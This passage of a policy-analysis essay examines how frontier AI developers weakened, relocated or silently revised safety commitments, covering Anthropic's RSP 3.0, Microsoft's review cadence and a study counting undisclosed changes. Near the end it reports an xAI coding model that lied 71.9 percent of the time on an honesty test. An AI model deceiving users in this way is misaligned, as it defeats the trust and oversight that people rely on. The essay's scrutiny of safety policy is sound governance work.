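| Marking AI-generated content | Included | Absent from the four layers |
| Duration | Until regulation covers substantially the same issues | Applies whether or not lawmakers later adopt the measures |

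The Joint Commitment is stronger on internal governance. According to the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the outside assessment should establish whether controls and monitoring "are operating as intended". An outside expert who red-teams a model can find that it helps with a cyberattack, but has no particular reason to check whether the company fixed the problem afterwards, as an auditor of the controls would.

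It is much weaker at informing the public. If the auditor finds that a company's controls have failed, the company can share that finding only with its board and still follow all four layers. An audit of controls against cyberattacks also would not replace the 2023 commitments on discrimination and on marking fake images.

Neither document comes with penalties. Duball writes that Trump described the new one as "morally binding", and Mascellino writes that he told reporters AI companies should police themselves. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, also welcomes the new document as a step towards self-regulation, but finds that it leaves other questions about governing AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, disagreed, arguing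 that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The Joint Commitment cannot end the 2023 commitments, whoever is right about self-regulation, because it isn't regulation. Companies that made both sets of commitments, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, should still be keeping both under the terms they agreed to.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

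Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), used to contain a stronger promise than either White House document. From 2023, Anthropic committed to stop training a model, and not to deploy it, if the company could not guarantee safeguards that met its internal standards. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, as Futurism reported.

The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and some measures that Anthropic once required of itself are now among the recommendations. The Greek Courier (2026) reports that Anthropic replaced hard commitments with "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and said it would grade its own progress towards them.

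Suppose a chemical company had promised to shut its plant whenever the filters failed, then replaced the promise with a recommendation that all chemical companies do the same. The rule might survive almost word for word and apply to many more plants, but no plant would have to close. Anthropic's recommendations likewise bind no one until other developers adopt them or a legislature turns them into law.

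Anthropic gave two main reasons. The industry had not reached the consensus about the risks that Anthropic had hoped for. Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and more careful ones would become less able to study how to make it safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

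If this argument is correct, the old commitment was a mistake and needed no replacement. If Anthropic paused and its rivals carried on at the same speed, it would lose its influence and delay the danger very little, but a pause by a leading company could achieve a great deal if it led regulators or other developers to act. Nobody has tried it, so both views rest on guesses about how competitors and governments would behave.

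A commitment to stop can also be useful even if the company never has to stop. It gives the company a deadline for its safeguards, because a valuable product will be delayed if they aren't ready. Goals that the company grades itself on create less pressure, since it can give itself a poor grade and release the model anyway.

*Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, from the Center for AI Safety, warns of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, giving every developer more reason to loosen theirs further. Before version 3.0 appeared, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) had raised a similar concern in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, finding that several developers measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Anthropic could reply that only an industry-wide rule can end such a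 cycle, and that this is why it recommends one. That may be true, but in the meantime Anthropic has removed one of the few promises that did not depend on its rivals' actions.

Under the newer policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether it should continue developing and deploying them. It shares the reports with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect board members. Outside parties also review them. The reports can expose a bad decision, but they don't require Anthropic to change it.

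Anthropic explained the revision in a blog post at the time, and Zhu notes that the company has released a marked-up comparison with every revision of the policy since version 2.2. On its Transparency Hub, however, Anthropic writes only that it updated the RSP in February 2026 "to reflect our current understanding", and that it "will implement additional safeguards" when models reach certain thresholds. The summary does not mention that the company gave up its commitment to stop.

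### The Frontier Compliance Framework and its missing versions

In December 2025, Anthropic published a second safety framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and other rules. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a similar role. The RSP remains Anthropic's voluntary policy, and the company says the policy may go beyond legal requirements or differ from them.

Anthropic's RSP and its compliance framework do not cover all the same risks. According to Anthropic's summary, the RSP's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in areas such as AI development. The compliance framework adds cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation, but Anthropic does not list automated research among the risks it covers. An RSP promise about automated research therefore does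 not become legally enforceable just because Anthropic also has a compliance framework.

A commitment that moves from the RSP to the compliance framework can gain legal force under SB 53, but Stelling and colleagues caution that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. Vague wording makes this harder to settle. Stelling and colleagues also scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria for good risk management, and the highest score, Anthropic's, was only 34 percent.

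Anthropic's commitment to security audits moved from the policy to the compliance framework. Version 2.2 of the RSP called for plans to audit the company's security programme and report the findings to management. Anthropic expected the audits to include independent checks of its threat models and risk assessments, tests of a sample of its controls, and attacks by expert testers. On its hub, Anthropic describes its practice only in general terms. It engages "independent assessors to evaluate the effectiveness of our cybersecurity measures", periodically takes part in outside testing schemes, and makes the resulting certificates and reports available online.

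| Point | RSP 2.2 | Anthropic's 2026 summary of its practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the audit examines | Threat models, risk assessments and a sample of controls | The effectiveness of cybersecurity measures |
| Who examines it | Independent reviewers and expert testers | Independent assessors |
| Who sees the results | Management | People who consult Anthropic's online Trust Center |
| Form of words | Plans, with expected contents | A description of present practice |

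The old wording was weaker than the word "audit" suggests, because Anthropic promised to develop plans and only expected them to have the listed contents. The summary describes broader disclosure but omits the list. A company could meet that general description by having its ordinary office systems assessed, without anyone testing whether attackers could break into the servers that hold its most dangerous models. Anthropic may well do far more, but California can hold it only to what the compliance framework specifies, so the missing details matter more in a legal document than they did in a voluntary one.

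Outsiders also have trouble tracking changes to that document. Anthropic's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier texts from the portal that hosts the document, so readers cannot check the changes Anthropic describes. Checking whether the commitment to audits stayed intact when version 3.0 of the RSP appeared in February would require one of the withdrawn texts.

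In its compliance framework, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications on SB 53's timetable, but the changelog does not keep the old text available. Anthropic's voluntary policy is therefore easier to audit than the framework, which carries legal force, because the policy comes with marked-up comparisons.

### Microsoft's review interval

Microsoft used to review its safety framework every six months. In 2026 it changed this to at least once a year, saying it did so to align with regulation.

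The explanation is accurate but incomplete. Signatories of the EU Code, including Microsoft, must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, and SB 53 sets the same interval for large developers. These requirements gave Microsoft a reason to promise an annual review, but not to abandon a more frequent one, since a company that reviews its framework every six months already meets them.

The change could still have practical advantages. A company that answers to several regulators may want a single timetable, and one thorough review a year could be more useful than two hurried ones. The words "at least" also let Microsoft review the document sooner if a model surprises it. But a year is a long time for a document about the most capable AI models to go without review. Anthropic revised its compliance framework three times in about seven months, which suggests a developer can find plenty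 to change between annual reviews.

Microsoft's promise became firmer in one sense, because regulators can now require the yearly review, whereas nobody could have penalised the company for missing a voluntary six-monthly one. However, Microsoft is no longer committed to reviews more frequent than the required minimum.

Laws like SB 53 may encourage this trade, because they give a developer's lawyers a reason to recommend deleting any enforceable promise above the legal minimum. A legislature could reduce that incentive by raising the minimum, or by requiring a company to give a specific reason for weakening a promise that already complied with the law.

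### Telling the three kinds of successor apart

A useful test is whether the developer would break a current policy or law by doing less than it used to. If Anthropic skipped an audit that its compliance framework clearly required, it would break that framework and could face a penalty. If it continued training a model without the safeguards it recommends to the industry, it would not breach the recommendation, because a recommendation imposes no duty. If Microsoft let eleven months pass between reviews, it would comply with its current policy but would have broken its old one.

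The Joint Commitment falls between a binding rule and a recommendation. A signatory that never appointed an outside auditor would break its promise, but Duball reports no mechanism for enforcing it. Critics could object publicly, but they would first have to find out, and the four layers don't require a company to disclose publicly whom it has appointed or what the auditor concluded.

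## How often dropped commitments survive in another document

Individual cases show that a dropped commitment can move to another document intact, move in reduced form or disappear, but they don't show how common each outcome is. Zhu counted the outcomes for safety frameworks. In the revisions that developers explained publicly, 31 commitments disappeared and 8 moved to another document or to a section of recommendations. Zhu found no successor for about four in five of these commitments.

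### Tracing commitments from one version to the next

Twenty companies have agreed to publish a safety framework, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve frameworks, along with whatever each developer had published about its revisions. Seven of the companies had issued at least two versions, which gave nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs for the main analysis. For most of the others, Anthropic had published a marked-up copy showing every edit.

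For each pair, Zhu listed the commitments in the earlier version and looked for a passage in the later version that dealt with the same matter, even if it had been reworded or moved within the document. Zhu then searched the later version for commitments that had no predecessor. This produced 710 rows, each classified as unchanged in substance, stronger, weaker, removed, new or relocated. A commitment counts as relocated when it survives only in a companion document or in a section of non-binding recommendations.

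A weakened commitment is sometimes hard to distinguish from a removed one. Anthropic's old promise to pause training counts as weakened, because version 3.0 of its policy still has the company delay development, but only when it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. Its promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards counts as removed, because version 3.0 contains nothing similar.

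The earlier versions in the twelve pairs contained roughly 540 commitments, and more than two-fifths of them did not materially change. Of the 306 that did, 230 (75 percent) became weaker, disappeared or moved. One of Zhu's rules raises this figure slightly, because it counts a commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another as weakened. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70 percent. Developers also added 173 commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision.

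### Which changes the developers disclosed

Four of the twelve pairs belong to xAI, which published no explanation of its revisions. For the other eight, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account, such as a changelog or an announcement, would learn that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction.

Companies announced some changes clearly, some only partly, and others not at all. Meta wrote in its changelog that its measure for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft wrote of "adjusting the update cadence" but didn't mention that its reviews would become less frequent. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" for testing its releases. The 2025 version has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve entries in OpenAI's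 changelog covers the difference.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a developer's account fails to identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways, depending on whether a partial announcement counts as silence:

- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 252 ÷ 392 = 64 percent
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes = 118 ÷ 392 = 30 percent

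Developers clearly announced the remaining 140 changes, or 36 percent. For about another third, they named the subject without saying what had happened to it.

| Outcome in the eight explained revisions | Material changes | Silent on the strict reading | Share silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened | 148 | 101 | 68% |
| Removed | 31 | 23 | 74% |
| Relocated | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 28 | 52% |
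| Added | 151 | 94 | 62% |
| Total | 392 | 252 | 64% |

Developers did not clearly disclose 70 percent of the changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. The gap nearly vanishes on the lenient reading, where the figures are 33 and 30 percent. Developers mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but were less likely to make clear that it had become weaker. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, including whether developers were hiding bad news, and suggests that the people who write changelogs may simply be describing the new features they worked on.

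Longer explanations did not reliably help. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy, and 58 of the 86 material changes were still silent on the strict reading. Accounts with more separate entries tended to do better, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. A marked-up copy worked best. Zhu also traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, for which Anthropic had published such a copy. The copy showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries clearly identified only three.

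The rates also depend on how finely one divides the text, because splitting one promise into three can turn one unannounced change into three. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the lenient rate fell to 20 percent and the strict rate to 49 percent, which still means that about half of the changed sections were not clearly announced.

Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version number. Most of the differences were trivial, such as the spelling of a name, but Meta had narrowed the scope of its whole framework to exclude models that merely matched the most capable ones available.

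### What the relocations imply for coverage claims

The eight explained revisions removed 39 commitments from frameworks, and 8 of those (21 percent) appeared in another document. This figure overstates how often a dropped commitment keeps its full force, because it includes commitments that moved into documents that are only recommendations. A commitment can also lose much of its detail when it moves into a binding document, as Anthropic's promise of security audits did.

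The 21 percent figure may underestimate how often a commitment survives in any form. Zhu compared the frameworks with nine companion documents, which did not include usage policies or model behaviour rules. OpenAI's persuasion category could not have counted as relocated, because all the destinations OpenAI named for it are outside those documents. Zhu also left out OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework when tracing the revision that dropped the category, because OpenAI published that framework thirteen months after the revision.

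Zhu also did not count how often developers claimed that something else covered a removed commitment, or check whether those claims were true. Developers are presumably more willing to make such a claim when they can point to a replacement, so the claims could be true much more often than one time in five. The one-in-five figure is more useful when a developer has said nothing. It is then safer to assume that the commitment is gone, at least from the developer's framework and the documents closest to it.

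However, a commitment dropped silently may still survive in another document. Six of the eight relocations were silent on the strict reading, meaning the developers could have pointed to the other document but did not clearly do so. A reader who noticed the gap in the framework would have had to search the company's other documents to find the missing text.

Researchers could run the same study on usage policies. Open Terms Archive, a public project that records changes to online services' terms, has followed 56 documents from 12 generative AI services since November 2025 and checks them twice a day. It started too late to capture OpenAI's removal of its military ban or its persuasion category, but it should make it easier to trace future commitments that move into usage policies. Companies may be no better at disclosing changes to these policies. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework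 for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026), a preliminary study of large internet platforms, reports that the platforms often change their terms with minimal, last-minute or no direct notice.

### How reliable the coding is

A language model from Anthropic's Claude family helped with the first pass of coding the 710 rows, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked the rest. Zhu also wrote the coding rules and formed the hypothesis, and no second person coded the material independently. The reliability checks were three repeat runs by the same model, a blind re-coding of 249 disputed rows, and a test in which two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty.

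Those two models' codings closely matched Zhu's on whether a change was material and what its outcome was. Zhu reports scores of 0.92 for outcome on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The scores for whether the developer had announced a change were only about 0.6, below the conventional minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The number of relocations depends on the outcome coding, where agreement was high, although a sample of fifty probably contained very few of the eight relocations.

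The lenient rate is the least stable result. It fell from 53 to 30 percent after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, because many changes moved from "silent" to "partly announced". The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent, so it is the better figure to rely on.

All the models that did the coding also came from Anthropic, whose revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. This doesn't show that the models favoured the company, and some of the findings reflect badly on it. But coding by a human team, or by another developer's model, would be a stronger check than more runs of Claude. Zhu has published the documents, rules and coding sheets needed for such a check.

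### Scores, grades and violation trackers

Most outside assessments measure how good a framework is at one moment. Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks against criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have closed much of the shortfall with known methods.

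Stelling and colleagues were able to compare versions of two companies' frameworks that were revised during their study. In February 2025, xAI had committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, its only related statement was that it "may" give such experts unredacted copies of its publications. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that oversaw its decisions, but its revised framework referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker promise without changelogs and reasons for the changes.

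They cited Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 as a better example. That is true of how it explained the decision to give up the pause but, by Zhu's count, not of how it handled most of the other changes.

Stelling and colleagues also noticed the loss of a commitment relevant to persuasion: OpenAI's 2023 framework included a dedicated workstream for finding and adding new categories of risk. A team doing that work could have added persuasion back if the evidence changed, or found a related danger that nobody had listed. In the later assessment, no company scored above 10 percent for its commitments to look for unknown risks.

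A score is less helpful for judging a coverage claim, because a company can drop one promise, add another and keep the same total. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* stays closer to the text by sorting provisions according to whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action. Two of the risk categories it applies cover much of what OpenAI used to call persuasion: disinformation and influence at scale, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The paper finds that OpenAI's framework allows evaluation of both but does not request it.

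That distinction is useful, but the paper's main result, that OpenAI demands no evaluation of any risk, follows partly from how the paper defines a demand. The paper argues that the framework is materially "nothing more than a PDF file", which is true of every company policy, however strict. It also analyses only one document, so it cannot show whether OpenAI's other rules make up for what the framework lacks.

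The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more. For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The indicators include military use and whistleblowing as well as safety frameworks, so a company can get credit for a protection wherever it appears. Anthropic came first with a C+. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause, and described this as a "moving goalpost".

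Anthropic's safety framework still received the highest grade, a B-, although one reviewer thought the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both judgements can be right, because a framework can be the best available and still be worse than it used to be, so the grade alone does not show that Anthropic gave anything up.

The grades also depend heavily on the reviewers, who decided for themselves how to weight each indicator. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which received a failing grade, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly. These are reasons to be careful with the rankings, but they matter less for the finding about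 pause pledges, which anyone can check against the old and new texts.

The Midas Project, which noticed that Anthropic had deleted its White House commitments, runs a tracker called Watchtower that also records cases in which a company seems to have broken its own rules. Gallagher describes one from August 2025 in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK, and a week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI defended the release by saying the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

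According to Zhu's data, xAI replaced the numerical threshold with general language about acceptable risk in June 2026 and published no account of the revision. Comparing only the texts would date the loss to that month, but the threshold had already failed to stop a release ten months earlier. Likewise, a coverage claim can be wrong if the replacement exists on paper but the developer doesn't apply it.

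Although Watchtower is good at catching such cases, it is a poor way to measure how common they are, because it records edits and violations that its staff find noteworthy and has no count of the promises companies kept.

### What the law makes developers explain

California's SB 53 and the EU Code require developers to explain revisions to their frameworks, but leave them a lot of discretion. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to justify a "material modification" (Mayer Brown, 2025), but does not define the phrase (DLA Piper, 2025). The requirement applies to the framework as a whole, so a developer might decide that deleting one promise from a long document does not qualify, and publish no justification.

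A developer's changelog can be truthful without naming the commitment that was lost, because it can give the reason for a change without describing the change itself. In March 2026 Anthropic revised the risk tiers in its compliance framework for all four systemic risks. According to its changelog, it did so "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". This doesn't tell readers whether any tier became stricter or looser, and Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier text they would need to find out. The same entry does disclose a specific addition, the company's first tiers for harmful manipulation.

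The EU Code's changelog must say how and why the framework changed, but a line such as "we made our governance provisions less prescriptive" would arguably meet the first requirement without identifying any provision. The EU's AI Office can at least compare the versions itself.

Neither set of rules covers what happens to a commitment after it moves to another document. A developer that moves a promise from its SB 53 framework to its usage policy has to justify the change if it is material. But the developer could delete the promise from the usage policy a month later, and SB 53's duty to explain revisions would not apply, because the usage policy is not the framework.

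There is no sign so far that the duty under California's SB 53 has made revisions clearer. The strict silent revision rate was 60 percent for the three explained revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent for the five after. With so few revisions, that difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the law made revisions less clear.

Zhu proposes that the law should require a list of every material change to a commitment, with the direction of each, in a form that readers can check against the text. Zhu thinks a marked-up copy would satisfy this, but that seems too generous. Such a copy marks deleted punctuation and deleted promises in the same way, and in the revision Zhu traced, nothing Anthropic published stated the direction of two of the five changes. A list and a marked-up copy together would work better, since readers could use each to find omissions in the other.

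Developers could object that they would still have to decide which changes are material, and that a long list would lead to disputes over trivial edits. The rule might also encourage vague commitments, because a company with few specific ones would have little to list when it changed them. The first problem is manageable if regulators adopt a definition like Zhu's. The second is harder and probably requires minimum standards for what a framework must contain. Gallagher argues for such standards and points out that current law does not stop a company from weakening its commitments. Listing the changes would show that a commitment had been weakened but would not prevent it.

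For coverage claims, the list would also need to name the document and passage where each removed commitment now stands, or state that it has no replacement. Zhu's proposal does not include this. Anthropic would then have had to link its old audit promise to the thinner text in its compliance framework, and OpenAI would have had to cite particular clauses for the persuasion test and the limit on release. Readers could compare the old and new texts on the seven points without first having to discover that anything had moved.
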